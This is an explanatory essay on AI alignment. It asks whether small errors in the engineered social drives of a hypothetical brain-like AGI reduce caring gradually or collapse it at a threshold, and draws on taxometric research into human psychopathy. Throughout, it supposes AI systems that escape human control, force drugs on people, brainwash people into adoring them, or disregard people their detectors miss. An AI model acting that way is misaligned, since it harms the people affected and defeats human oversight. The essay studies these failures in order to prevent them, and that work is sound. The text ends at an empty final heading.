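# Whether small defects in engineered social drives produce graded or threshold failures of caring

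## Social drives in brain-like AI, and what graded and threshold failure mean

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan on the same principles as the human brain. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have yet to invent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives scores for the results, and learns to favor actions that score well. "Model-based" means that the agent also learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. The reward function assigns the scores. Byrnes holds that people have a reward function too, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that all human desires, including compassion and the love of justice, grow out of it directly or indirectly.

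One proposal for making such an AI safe is to give it a reward function that imitates the part of the human one that makes people care about each other. Nobody has a complete description of how human compassion works, so programmers who tried to reproduce it would probably get something slightly wrong. The AI might then care slightly less than they intended, which would be a graded failure. Or it might behave well for small errors but stop caring altogether once the error passed a certain size, which would be a threshold failure. Programmers can tolerate some error if the failure is graded, but if there is a threshold, they need to know where it is.

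### What the programmers write and what the agent learns

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which consists of the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas, starts out random and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, houses the innate drives, and genes specify how it works. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine account of the same idea in Asterisk, compares the Learning Subsystem to an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start out random and change with training. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the reward function, which does the job of the innate drives.

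Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes rewards from desires. A reward is a signal inside the agent, so cheese isn't a reward, though eating it triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse. A desire is learned. Whatever concept was active just before a reward comes to seem good in itself to the agent, but only for as long as it keeps predicting reward. A programmer who wants a caring AI would therefore write a rule for giving out rewards, and the AI would learn its desires from those rewards. Any mistake in the rule affects behaviour through this learning process, which may shrink or enlarge the mistake.

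Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, the outlook is hopeless whatever anyone builds. This is a reasonable argument for looking at human drives first. But its conclusion depends on the word "sufficiently", and it doesn't specify how far an AI's drives could depart from the human pattern before the conclusion no longer held. Byrnes doesn't propose an exact copy. Human drives operate in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and he would rather leave out some of them, such as bloodlust and status-seeking.

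Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fall mostly outside this discussion. Byrnes thinks they get their abilities mainly by imitating people, and in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) he suggests they pick up some human-like concern for approval in the process. A brain-like AGI would have no such concern unless its programmers built it in, and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that it would otherwise be ruthless.

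### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

A social drive is a built-in source of reward that depends on other beings, for instance on how they feel. Two matter most here, and Byrnes coined the names for both.

Sympathy Reward is positive when a person believes that someone they regard as a friend feels good, and negative when they believe the friend feels bad. If a friend rings in tears after losing a job, the listener feels bad too, wants the distress to stop, and feels relief when the friend starts to cheer up. Believing that a friend is suffering is enough to make the listener feel bad, even if the friend isn't in the room.

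*Social drives 1* explains this last feature with the example of a spider. If only the sight of a spider produced a negative reward, a learning agent would soon learn to stop the negative reward by closing its eyes. Human brains avoid this because the system that produces the reward signal itself generalises from a spider in view to a spider one believes is near. A person who closes their eyes therefore still feels the unpleasantness and still wants to deal with the spider. On Byrnes's account, concern for a friend in another country works the same way. An engineered drive without this feature would reward the AI only for what it saw of people's feelings and leave it indifferent to feelings it didn't see.

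People get Approval Reward from believing that someone feels good when thinking about them. Byrnes gives the example of a person saving money to buy a car in three months. He thinks saving feels good right away, even though it looks like a sacrifice for a later benefit, because the saver feels proud and tells friends about the plan, or at least imagines telling them. Imagined approval counts too, so people also get this reward for following a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes attributes pride, self-image and norm-following to Approval Reward. He contrasts it with a programmer secretly pressing a reward button after noticing that a robot has followed the rules. He expects the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rules, which is a much less reassuring desire.

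Byrnes wants both drives in the AI because each would be dangerous or insufficient alone. Sympathy Reward favours pleasant feelings however they come about, so a powerful agent with no other motive might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. People feel a weaker version of this pull. If a magical antidepressant existed, sympathy would give them some reason to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink. They would refrain mostly because of Approval Reward, which includes respect for what other people want. The two drives also have hostile counterparts, one that makes an enemy's suffering feel good and one that makes picking fights feel good. Byrnes thinks programmers could and probably should omit these, though he worries that removing a major emotion entirely might interfere with how the AI models other people's feelings.

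Much of this is conjecture about the brain. In the comments under *Social drives 2* (2025), his companion piece on Approval Reward, Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons he has in mind for distinguishing friend from enemy. The two drives are still useful as a specification, because we can ask what would follow from installing them badly even if human brains work differently.

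### Psychopathy as the human comparison

In humans, psychopathy combines working intelligence with weak caring. Psychologists use the word for a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and readiness to use other people. Byrnes usually writes "sociopathy". In a comment under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, a reader asked whether sociopaths are the way they are because their Approval Reward is very weak. The reply was that this was basically right, and that their Sympathy Reward was weak too. Another reader pointed out that psychopaths can learn language and get things done in the world. Byrnes also thinks that Approval Reward affects what people want more than how capable they are of getting it.

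He guesses that physiological arousal, the body's response to an important person or event, acts as a multiplier on sympathy, so someone whose arousal is low from birth would feel less sympathy for everybody. He distinguishes these people from a second group who are also diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder but whose main problem is anger. He offers all of this with low confidence. He also suspects that sociopaths are at the extreme end of a distribution of personality traits that everyone has to some degree. Researchers have tested a version of that idea with taxometric studies, which use statistical methods to tell a distinct class of people from the far end of a continuum.

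The comparison with human psychopaths only partly holds. Chronically low arousal also causes boredom and thrill-seeking, and Byrnes attributes the laziness and impulsiveness of sociopaths to it. An AI could have weak social drives without these traits, and so lack the carelessness that often exposes human psychopaths.

### From a defect to an outcome

A defect is any departure of an engineered social drive from its intended strength, scope, sign or content. We can trace a defect's effect on behaviour through the agent's caring weight, which is how much another's gain or loss counts in the agent's choices relative to its other aims. An agent with a weight of 1 counts a person's loss as heavily as an equal loss of its own, and an agent with a weight of 0.5 counts it half as heavily. Partial caring means either a weight above zero but below the intended one, or caring that covers only part of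 what matters to people.

The weight summarises how an agent chooses and need not appear as a number in its code. It fits Sympathy Reward better than Approval Reward, which produces pride and concern for self-image more than a tallying of gains and losses. We can still infer a weight for a proud and honest agent by asking how large a gain it would take for it to harm someone.

A defect in the code changes the caring weight, which changes the agent's choices, which change the outcome. Each of these effects can be smooth or can contain a jump.

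The first link could be graded. People differ in how strongly they feel Sympathy Reward, and Byrnes believes that much of human personality comes from differences in the strength of innate drives. If an engineered drive has a similar strength setting, a slightly low setting could plausibly produce a slightly low weight. But Byrnes also thinks that the brain places each person on a continuous scale from enemy to friend, with a "phase change" at zero, because one cell group handles friends, another handles enemies, and each inhibits the other. He compares this to hunger, where fullness and appetite shade into each other but the cells behind each have their own effects. A small error near zero could then turn concern into hostility.

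Strengthening a social drive doesn't necessarily increase caring. In the same comment thread, Byrnes compares a person who finds one piece of litter in a park and picks it up with a person who finds a dumpster's worth and goes to another part of the park. Distress at someone else's pain may work similarly, making people help up to a point and shut the sufferer out beyond it. If so, a drive set too high could produce less caring than one set correctly. The remark is speculative and concerns one reader's description of her own life, but it is a reason to treat the reward setting and the caring weight as separate quantities.

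The third link depends on what the agent can do. Byrnes compares an AGI that mainly shares its conclusions with people to one that acts on them by itself. He thinks it matters more to get the second one's notion of goodness exactly right, since it can build whatever future it wants. A flaw in caring that would lead the second AGI to build a bad world would only lead the first to give bad advice, unless the first were persuasive enough to bring about the same result.

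The links also compound. If each of three links triples a small change, the whole chain multiplies it by 27, so the chain can appear from outside to jump even though no link does.

### One choice and a hundred choices

In a graded failure, a small defect causes a small loss of caring behaviour and a larger defect causes a larger loss. In a threshold failure, caring behaviour changes little until the defect reaches a certain size, then changes abruptly. The second link, from weight to choices, produces either kind of failure, depending on which choices the agent faces.

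Suppose an act gives the agent a gain of 10 and causes a person a loss of 12. The agent multiplies the person's loss by its caring weight *w* and acts if its own gain is larger, which happens when 10 > 12*w*, or when *w* is below about 0.83. At a weight of 0.85, the person's loss counts as 10.2 and the agent refrains. At 0.80, the loss counts as 9.6 and the agent acts. The fall from 0.85 to 0.80 therefore changes the agent's choice, although the larger fall from 1 to 0.85 does not.

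Now give the agent 100 acts, each with its own ratio of gain to cost, and let those ratios run evenly from 0 to 1. Every one of these acts does more harm than good, and the agent performs those whose ratio is above its weight. So the share of harmful acts that it performs is

share = 1 − *w*.

The number of acts the agent performs rises linearly as the weight falls. It performs 15 at a weight of 0.85, 20 at 0.80, and all of them at zero. Each act still has its own tipping point, but these lie at different weights, so a small fall in weight passes only a few of them.

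The first slips do less net harm than the line suggests. Suppose each of the 100 acts costs a person 12. A slightly deficient agent first takes up the acts where its gain nearly matches that harm, so the excess of harm over gain grows with the square of the shortfall. This excess is 600(1 − *w*)², which is 13.5 at a weight of 0.85, 24 at 0.80 and 600 at zero. The total harm to people, without subtracting the agent's gains, is proportional to the number of acts, and comes to 180, 240 and 1,200 at the same weights.

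The smoothness comes mostly from the variety of the choices, not their number. If the agent met the 10-against-12 act a hundred times, or if a hundred copies of the agent each met it once, all hundred choices would flip together at a weight of 0.83. Variety also doesn't smooth out a jump in the first link. If a flaw makes the weight drop suddenly from 0.85 to 0.40, the number of harmful acts jumps from 15 to 60, because every choice uses the same weight.

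A single irreversible choice can't be averaged with other choices or offset by later ones. Suppose the agent has one opportunity to escape human control for good, and the ratio of its gain to the human cost is again 10 to 12. It stays if the weight it gives the human cost is above 0.83 and leaves if the weight is below 0.83. Someone who doesn't know the ratio beforehand, and thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, would calculate that a fall in the weight from 0.85 to 0.80 raises the chance of escape from 15 to 20 per cent. The risk is then graded even though the result is all or nothing. That would be nearly as good as a graded result for an insurer covering thousands of independent cases, but it helps people who face the case once much less.

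### Steep curves, empty ranges and separate classes

A steep curve can look like a threshold. Suppose the 100 ratios are spaced evenly between 0.80 and 0.85. An agent with a weight of 0.85 performs none of the acts and an agent with a weight of 0.80 performs all of them, which looks like a collapse. Yet within that range, a fall of 0.01 in the weight adds 20 acts and a fall of 0.005 adds 10, so smaller falls cause smaller changes. At a true threshold, such as when all the ratios equal 10/12, even the smallest fall across that value adds all 100 acts. On a steep curve, programmers can keep making the agent safer by setting the weight more precisely, and a test might catch the first bad acts before the rest follow. But if they can only set the weight to within 0.05, the steep curve is as dangerous to them as a threshold.

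Byrnes's argument that a workable setting exists depends on the drive's effect growing gradually with its strength. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the argument as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that an arbitrarily strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other motive and an arbitrarily weak one would do nothing, so there should be a range in between where it does something important without taking over. The pessimist replies that this isn't airtight, then more or less accepts it and complains that nobody knows the right setting. The pessimist could also have objected that there would be no such range if the effect jumped straight from nothing to everything, and that the range would be too narrow to hit if the effect climbed steeply enough. People are some evidence that the range exists, since they feel sympathy in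 varying strengths and don't force bliss on one another, but that evidence is about human brains with roughly human powers.

At the lower end of that range, a weight of zero guarantees categorical disregard, meaning that another's welfare has no effect on what the agent does. An agent with a weight of 0.01 would still refuse a gain of 10 if the harm to a person exceeded 1,000, whereas one with a weight of zero would accept the gain however large the harm. In the evenly spread example, these agents perform 99 and 100 of the acts respectively, so only a case with enormous harm would clearly distinguish them.

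A positive weight can also amount to disregard. If the agent always stands to gain more than half as much as people stand to lose, a weight of 0.4 leads to the same conduct as a weight of zero. This is one way to interpret the optimist's claim that a very weak drive does nothing. Whether an agent disregards people therefore depends partly on the choices it faces, and can change while its caring stays the same.

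A threshold describes how behaviour responds as a defect grows, whereas a distinct class of minds depends on how individuals are distributed. If a thousand agents with weights spread evenly from 0 to 1 all face the 10-against-12 act, they divide sharply into those who do it and those who don't, though no gap separates their weights. If agents instead come in two types, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and face the hundred varied acts, they clearly form two classes, performing 90 and 10 harmful acts respectively, but the number of harmful acts still changes linearly with weight. Evidence that people vary in callousness only by degree would therefore describe how caring is distributed among humans, but would not show how any one agent's choices change as its caring weakens.

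## Whether findings on human psychopathy carry over to engineered drives

Psychologists have collected evidence of this kind since the 1990s, mostly from prisoners. Nearly all recent studies find that people differ in psychopathic traits by degree. This gives some support to the idea that an AI with human-like social drives would also fail by degree, so that a small mistake by its programmers would make it only slightly less caring. But the support is mainly for one kind of mistake, a drive whose strength is a little off.

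### How a taxometric analysis works

A trait is dimensional if people differ on it only by degree, and taxonic if some people form a distinct class, or taxon. Blood pressure is dimensional, so doctors have to choose a cut-off for calling it high, whereas pregnancy is taxonic and needs no such choice.

A chart of people's scores often can't show whether psychopathy is a distinct class or a matter of degree. Two classes with overlapping scores can merge into a single hump, and a badly chosen set of questions can produce two humps in a single population. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues therefore developed taxometric methods, which examine how several measures of a trait relate to one another. *Dimensions over categories*, a 2020 review of the field by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, reports that these methods were first used to test Meehl's conjecture that people vulnerable to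 schizophrenia form a class.

One of these methods works as follows. Suppose psychopaths are a class, and that on average they score 2 points higher than everyone else on callousness and 2 points higher on deceitfulness. Suppose also that the two traits are unrelated within each class. Researchers sort people by a third trait, such as impulsiveness, and then look at small groups of people who are about equally impulsive. Hardly anyone in the least impulsive group is a psychopath, so a person's callousness gives little clue to their deceitfulness. The same is true of the most impulsive group, where nearly everyone is a psychopath. In a mixed group, the two traits go together, because a high score on either suggests that the person is a psychopath. If a share *p* of the group belongs to the class, then

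covariance = 2 × 2 × *p*(1 − *p*).

The covariance, which measures how strongly the two traits rise and fall together, is 0.19 when 5 per cent of the group are psychopaths, 1 when half are, and 0.19 again when 95 per cent are. A peak like this indicates a distinct class. If the trait is dimensional, the covariance should be about the same in every group.

Another method splits the sample in two at many levels of one trait and compares the two parts on a second trait. If the sample contains a distinct class, the difference between the parts is greatest when the split falls at the class's boundary. On a continuum, the difference is usually smallest for splits near the middle. Researchers look for agreement between several such methods because each uses different mathematics.

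Real curves are often hard to read, and a continuous trait that is rare in its extreme form can produce a curve much like that of a small class. In 2007, John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a way to reduce the guesswork. Researchers generate artificial data that match the real data in sample size, spread and correlations. Some of the artificial data sets contain a class and others don't. The researchers run the same analysis on all of them and calculate

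index = *D* / (*D* + *T*),

where *D* is the distance of the real curve from the simulated dimensional curves and *T* is its distance from the simulated taxonic ones. If *D* is 0.02 and *T* is 0.06, the index is 0.25, which favours a dimension. By convention, a value below 0.45 counts as dimensional, a value above 0.55 counts as taxonic, and anything between is ambiguous. In simulated data with a known structure, the index gave the right answer 99.4 per cent of the time when researchers averaged it over several methods, as Haslam and colleagues report.

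### Studies that looked for a class of psychopaths

Most of the studies of adults use a version of Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. A trained rater scores an offender on 20 items, preferably after interviewing the offender and reading their file, for a total of up to 40. Researchers commonly classify people who score 30 or more as psychopaths. One group of items covers callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation, and comes closest to measuring a lack of Sympathy Reward. The other covers impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour.

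Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1994), in *Psychopathy as a Taxon*, reported that psychopaths form a distinct class. They analysed the psychopathy checklist scores of 653 serious offenders who had been assessed or treated at a maximum-security institution. Childhood problem behaviour also indicated a distinct class, but adult criminal history varied continuously and was not enough by itself to reveal one.

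Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, doubt this result for three reasons. Harris, Rice and Quinsey worked from files alone, which tend to record offences better than emotional life. The peak in their curve was so low that the curve would have looked flat on a chart with a taller axis. Harris and colleagues also combined different groups of offenders, which can make a class appear where there isn't one. A sample of jockeys and basketball players would seem to contain two kinds of people, although height varies by degree. Guay and colleagues make the same complaint about Vasey and colleagues (2005), who reported a class after adding 60 juvenile offenders to a sample of 283 schoolchildren and 43 boys with severe emotional, behavioural or learning problems.

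They also observed, which is more important for engineered drives, that the class in the 1994 study appeared only in the impulsive and antisocial items. So even if the class was real, it was not evidence that people who lack sympathy form a class.

Later studies mostly found no distinct class of psychopaths. Marcus, John and Edens (2004), in *A taxometric analysis of psychopathic personality*, found none among 309 jail and prison inmates who filled out a questionnaire about themselves. This is weak evidence on its own, because habits of answering, such as trying to look good, can hide a class. Edens, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, avoided that problem by using the checklist with 876 prison inmates and patients in court-ordered drug treatment. They found no compelling support for a class, even with the combination of items used in the 1994 study.

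Guay and colleagues then analysed 4,865 male offenders from 15 samples in Canada and the United States, all assessed by both interview and file review. Of these, 927 scored 30 or more, so a class of psychopaths, if one existed, should have been large enough to find. The index was 0.27 on each of the two main methods. For the four items that deal with emotion, such as callousness and lack of remorse, it was 0.13 and 0.29. These items are the closest the study comes to measuring caring, and their results point clearly towards a dimension.

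The results for subgroups are less consistent. When the researchers combined the emotional items with those on charm and manipulation and looked only at maximum-security inmates, one method gave 0.60 and the other 0.44. None of their main analyses showed a peak that would indicate a class, and this disagreement is only weak evidence for one, but it does mean the most severe offenders are not the clearest case of a continuum.

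Young people show the same pattern as adults. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* (2007) covered delinquent boys, 757 with scores on a youth version of the checklist and 489 with scores on a self-report questionnaire. All the analyses favoured a continuous dimension over a discrete class. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports the same for callous-unemotional traits, the psychologists' term for a lack of guilt and empathy in the young. That result is especially relevant because these traits don't include impulsiveness or criminal history.

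Psychopathy is typical of personality in this respect. Haslam and colleagues combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index, on subjects from depression to handedness. Findings of a dimension outnumbered findings of a class by about five to one. For personality disorders other than schizotypy, a group that includes psychopathy, the average index was 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.36). According to the review, earlier researchers kept finding classes because they did not use the index. Without it, 58 per cent of findings were of a class, compared with 17 per cent with it.

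### Whether harm rises steadily with psychopathy

A smooth spread of traits could still go with a jump in harm once people's scores reached some level.

Psychopathy correlates with harm in many studies. In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population*, a survey of British households, people with higher scores were more likely to have been violent, in prison or homeless. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a meta-analysis of 167 results covering 47,622 people, gives a correlation of 0.30 between psychopathy and sexual aggression overall. The correlation with rape alone was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

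Correlations like these can't show whether harm rises steadily with score or jumps at a threshold. If scores were spread evenly from lowest to highest, and everyone in the top tenth committed a certain offence while nobody else did, the correlation between score and offence would be about 0.52. That is higher than any correlation the meta-analysis gives for sexual aggression in general, yet among the lower nine-tenths of people, a higher score would make no difference. To detect a jump, researchers would need to plot the rate of harm at each score and look for a bend.

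Guay and colleagues argue indirectly that harm rises steadily with psychopathy. They cite research by Raymond Knight, a coauthor, in which the components of psychopathy predicted sexual coercion about equally well among criminals, noncriminals, juveniles and adults. If coercion began only above a high score, psychopathy should predict little among noncriminals, few of whom would score that high. They conclude that psychopathy's contribution to rape is gradual. This is reasonable, but psychopathy would also predict coercion equally well in all four groups if harm rose in several jumps, some of them at low scores.

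A steady rise might also reflect impulsiveness more than weak caring. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on prisoners, describes a meta-analysis in which juvenile delinquency was more strongly linked to impulsivity than to callous-unemotional traits. Among young offenders, the items on lifestyle and antisocial behaviour were the most consistent predictors of further offences. An AI with weak social drives need not be impulsive, so even a smooth curve for human offenders may not describe the AI.

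The checklist also barely distinguishes between ordinary people. Most people in the British survey had no psychopathic traits at all, though presumably some cared about strangers much more than others did. The psychologist Abigail Marsh has studied the caring end of the range by recruiting people who had given a kidney to a stranger. In 2014, she and her colleagues reported that the right amygdala, part of a brain region involved in fear and other emotions, was on average larger in 19 such donors than in a comparison group and responded more strongly to frightened faces. Studies of psychopaths had found the opposite pattern, and Marsh proposes a continuum of caring with psychopaths near one end and these donors near the other. Her results make it more plausible that the same mechanism operates across the whole range. But the sample was small, and averages for people at the two ends and in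 the middle can't rule out a jump somewhere in between.

### From differences between people to defects in one mind

The argument for expecting a graded failure is that human caring varies by degree and the AI would have the same kind of drives as people, so a small defect in its drives would cause a small failure.

The first premise is well supported, but it is about differences between people, while the conclusion is about a single mind. The taxometric studies can still contribute, as a simple model shows. In the model, the strength of social drives varies smoothly from person to person. Everyone has twenty possible signs of caring, such as remorse, and each sign disappears if the person's drives are too weak.

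If all twenty lamps in each house go out at the same voltage, every house will be either fully lit or fully dark. A taxometric analysis of the lamps would then indicate two classes of house, even though the voltage varies smoothly from house to house. If the lamps go out at different voltages, the houses will range gradually from fully lit to fully dark, and the analysis would indicate a continuous dimension.

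Checklist raters score how people feel and behave, and have no direct measure of the drives underneath. If caring collapsed all at once below some strength of drive, and a fair number of offenders were below it, those offenders should have stood out as a separate class. The lack of such a class is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse. This is the most useful evidence the human studies offer for graded failure, and it tells us a little about how caring depends on the drives as well as how caring is distributed.

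A study of 4,865 offenders could still miss a very rare collapse of caring. If one offender in 500 had lost all caring, the sample would include about ten such people, probably too few to notice. Haslam and colleagues doubt that researchers have missed many rare classes, because studies with larger samples were, if anything, slightly more likely to favour a dimension. That is more reassuring about disorders that affect one person in fifty than about a failure that almost no human brain has undergone.

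A smooth total score can hide the abrupt loss of a single trait. Each item on the psychopathy checklist is worth at most 2 of the 40 points, and the standard deviation in Guay and colleagues' sample was 7.9, so a person who lost all remorse but was otherwise unchanged would score only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. That may be about right for a prison psychologist, who wants to know how someone will generally behave. But a total score would be a poor way to assess an AI that had one chance to escape human control, because the outcome could depend on one particular scruple.

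Comparing people whose social drives differ in strength is also different from weakening the drives of one person. People with weak social drives have usually had them since childhood and have had years to learn other reasons to behave well, such as avoiding punishment. Someone whose drives weakened overnight might act quite differently. Brain injuries, and experiments that destroy particular cells in animals, provide more direct evidence about this sudden change. However, an AI trained from the beginning with a slightly wrong reward function would resemble the person born with weak drives. Findings on psychopathy therefore apply better to mistakes that programmers make before training than to damage that occurs afterwards.

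### One large cause or many small ones

Meehl thought that a genuine class usually points to one distinct cause, such as a single gene, which he called a specific etiology. A trait that depends on many small causes tends to vary by degree. Human callousness probably has many causes, including genes and experiences that each make a small difference, whereas a single programming error can have a large effect on an engineered drive.

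Suppose a hundred independent causes each raise or lower a person's sympathy by 1 point, with equal probability. About 96 per cent of people will be within 20 points of the average, and fewer than one in a billion will be 60 or more points below it. One misplaced decimal point in a reward function could put an AI that far below in a single step. A study of these people can't show whether caring still declines gradually at 60 points below the average, because it includes nobody there.

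Some errors don't fall on this scale. A programmer might reverse a sign and so reward the AI for other people's distress, or might reward it for smiling faces instead of happiness. Such an AI would have a strong drive towards the wrong thing rather than weak sympathy, so a person with slightly less sympathy than average is no guide to how it would behave.

Human and engineered causes differ less sharply than this suggests. Programmers can also make small errors, such as setting the strength of a drive 5 per cent too low. And a continuum doesn't prove that the causes were small. Guay and colleagues point out that a measure can vary smoothly even when it has distinct causes, as geneticists have argued about intelligence. They describe earlier research that sorted high scorers on the checklist into two types, one calm, dominant and detached, and the other hostile and poorly controlled. Mixing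 the types might hide a class that researchers would see if they studied each type separately.

This possibility doesn't clearly favour either graded or threshold failure. If some people are callous because of one large biological fault and still blend in with everyone else, then large faults can have graded effects. Alternatively, such people might differ sharply from others in ways that the checklist is too crude to pick up. Guay and his co-authors suggest looking for classes with measures closer to the biology, such as laboratory tests of emotion, because the checklist mostly records how a person deals with other people. Engineered drives would also be hard to relate to the checklist. Programmers would set the reward signals directly, but nobody has a way to convert an error in those signals into points on the checklist.

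Learning is another possible source of distinct classes. Haslam and colleagues list six psychological conditions that might be taxonic: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of rage), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. They note that most of these involve particular behaviours or preferences, and speculate that people may come to belong to a class through learning. For example, someone who enjoys betting slightly more than average might bet more often, come to crave it, and bet more often still, until the habit sets them apart from people who began with nearly the same tastes.

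A brain-like AGI would learn its desires from rewards, so a similar process could turn a slightly weak social drive into a large difference in what the AI wants. This is only a possibility for now. Most of the six candidates rest on one finding and one independent replication. Psychopathy isn't among them, although callous people also learn from rewards.

### Similar brains, upbringings and powers

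The second premise, that the AI would have the same kind of drives as people, requires more than a similarity between two reward functions. The offenders whom Guay and colleagues studied differed in callousness but had much else in common. They had human brains, and nearly all of them must have grown up among people who praised, scolded and looked after them. They needed other people's cooperation to get most of what they wanted, and the police arrested them when they did enough harm.

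Any of these conditions might be what makes human failures gradual. A person with weak sympathy may still keep promises for fear of losing friends or a job. Without those reasons, a small difference in sympathy might matter far more. The studies can't separate the effect of the drives from that of the surroundings, because the surroundings hardly vary. An AI might differ from people in all of these respects at once.

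Power is the clearest example. Each participant in a prison study could do only as much damage as one person can, so we know how harm varies with psychopathy only among people with that much power. Harm could rise more steeply with psychopathy in an agent that can do more damage, even if its drives are an exact copy of human ones. History and psychology provide some evidence about what power does to people, but the taxometric studies provide none.

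### Copying the mechanism's tolerance for error

The best defence of the inference is that a copy of the human mechanism might share its tolerance for error. No two people have the same social drives, because their genes and their experiences in the womb and in childhood differ, yet most people care enough about others to live among them. In the British household survey, only 0.6 per cent of adults reached the cut-off for psychopathy. If human social drives stopped working whenever one of their settings was slightly off, that figure should be much higher.

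So the human mechanism seems to have a margin for error at least as wide as ordinary human variation. If programmers aimed for the middle of the human range, a small mistake in either direction would leave the AI with drives like those of many real people. This argument is better than the original inference because it concerns the mechanism itself. It also explains why the human evidence might carry over even though the AI would be a different kind of thing from a person.

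How far findings on human psychopathy apply to engineered drives depends on how closely those drives copy human ones, and Byrnes's proposal leaves some human drives out. Programmers might also write a simpler rule that matches human sympathy in the cases they test. Such a rule could have none of the human mechanism's margin for error.

Some of the tolerance may also come from having several drives. A person with weak sympathy may still behave decently out of pride or a wish for approval. If an AI's Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward relied on the same code to judge what people feel, one bug could weaken both, and neither could make up for the other. The two may also fail together in sociopaths. A programmer who wanted to give an AI the same tolerance as humans would need to know which parts of the brain fail independently, and nobody knows that yet.

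Still, human variation is the only large natural experiment on social drives of this kind, since billions of people have lived with slightly different versions of them. If the differences between humans and an AI are a reason to set this evidence aside, they also make a threshold failure uncertain. For an AI that faithfully copies the human drives except that one is 5 per cent too weak, and that has no more power than a person, a graded failure is the better guess.

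## How different kinds of defect fail

If programmers make a drive slightly too weak, it should usually fail by degree. They could also build a drive that responds to the wrong set of beings, leave out Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward, reverse a sign so that the AI enjoys suffering, or reward something that only resembles what they wanted, such as looking honest. Any of these four mistakes can produce complete disregard for someone, or something worse, even if the error is in a single line of code.

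### Weak drives and badly drawn moral circles

A weak drive lowers the caring weight for everyone at once. The harm then grows gradually across varied choices, so programmers have some chance of noticing the problem while it is small.

A drive can also work at full strength but respond to too few beings. The "moral circle" is the set of beings whose feelings matter to an agent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. Learning reliably brings family members into the circle and leaves bacteria out, but people differ about the beings in between. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because friends do.

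An AI whose circle of concern was too small might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, while one whose circle was too large might divert resources from people to the "welfare" of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks programmers could use ordinary machine learning to build the detectors that set this circle, and his gut feeling is that the detectors should be tuned to people only. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to.

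A small error in scope can look like a small error in strength. Suppose an AI deals with 100 people and can perform the 100 varied acts described earlier against each of them, with each act doing 12 units of harm. If its caring weight is 0.98 for everybody, it performs 2 harmful acts against each person, or 200 in total. If its weight is 1 for 98 people but its detector misses the other two, it performs all 100 acts against each of those two, also 200 in total. A test that counted harmful acts would give both AIs the same score. But total harm exceeds total gain by 24 for the AI that slightly undervalues everyone and by 1,200 for the AI that overlooks two people, because nothing restrains the second AI from the worst acts against them.

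The total harm from a scope error may grow gradually if a worse detector misses a few more people, but for each person it misses, caring falls from full to none. A detector that depends on faces and voices could miss a whole class of people at once, such as those the AI knows only through written records.

Learning might soften or move this boundary. Byrnes thinks people constantly choose, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and tend to choose whichever feels better. An AI that learned this way might shut out the people whose suffering was most unpleasant to think about, who could be the ones most in need of help.

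### One drive without the other

Byrnes worries that Sympathy Reward on its own could lead an AI to force drugs on people. He thinks an AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might also kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. Such an AI wouldn't lack sympathy, and strengthening its sympathy would make it more dangerous.

The amount of Approval Reward needed to restrain such an AI depends on the act. Suppose that secretly drugging an unhappy friend produces 10 units of pleasure and violates the friend's wishes by 15 units, while keeping someone drugged by force for life produces 100 units of pleasure and violates their wishes by 500. Suppose also that the AI counts the pleasure in full and multiplies the violation by a weight *a*, which depends on its Approval Reward. It drugs the friend when *a* is below 0.67 (10 >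 15*a*) and uses lifelong force when *a* is below 0.2 (100 > 500*a*). Programmers who weakened Approval Reward step by step would therefore see minor offences before major ones. They would get no such warning if they left it out from the start.

Sympathy should give an AI some reason not to drug people against their will, since people hate it. But their distress would end once the drug took effect, and an AI that added up pleasure over a lifetime would give a few bad minutes little weight.

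The effects of Approval Reward without Sympathy Reward are harder to predict. The pessimist in Byrnes's imagined debate warns that an AI motivated by admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The optimist replies that Approval Reward also makes people proud of their virtues. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash them. If the optimist is right, an AI with pride but no sympathy might treat people decently wherever it had learned a norm that protected them. It would have no reason to help where no norm applied, so its failures would be patchy and depend on which norms it had learned.

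### Reversed signs and convincing imitations

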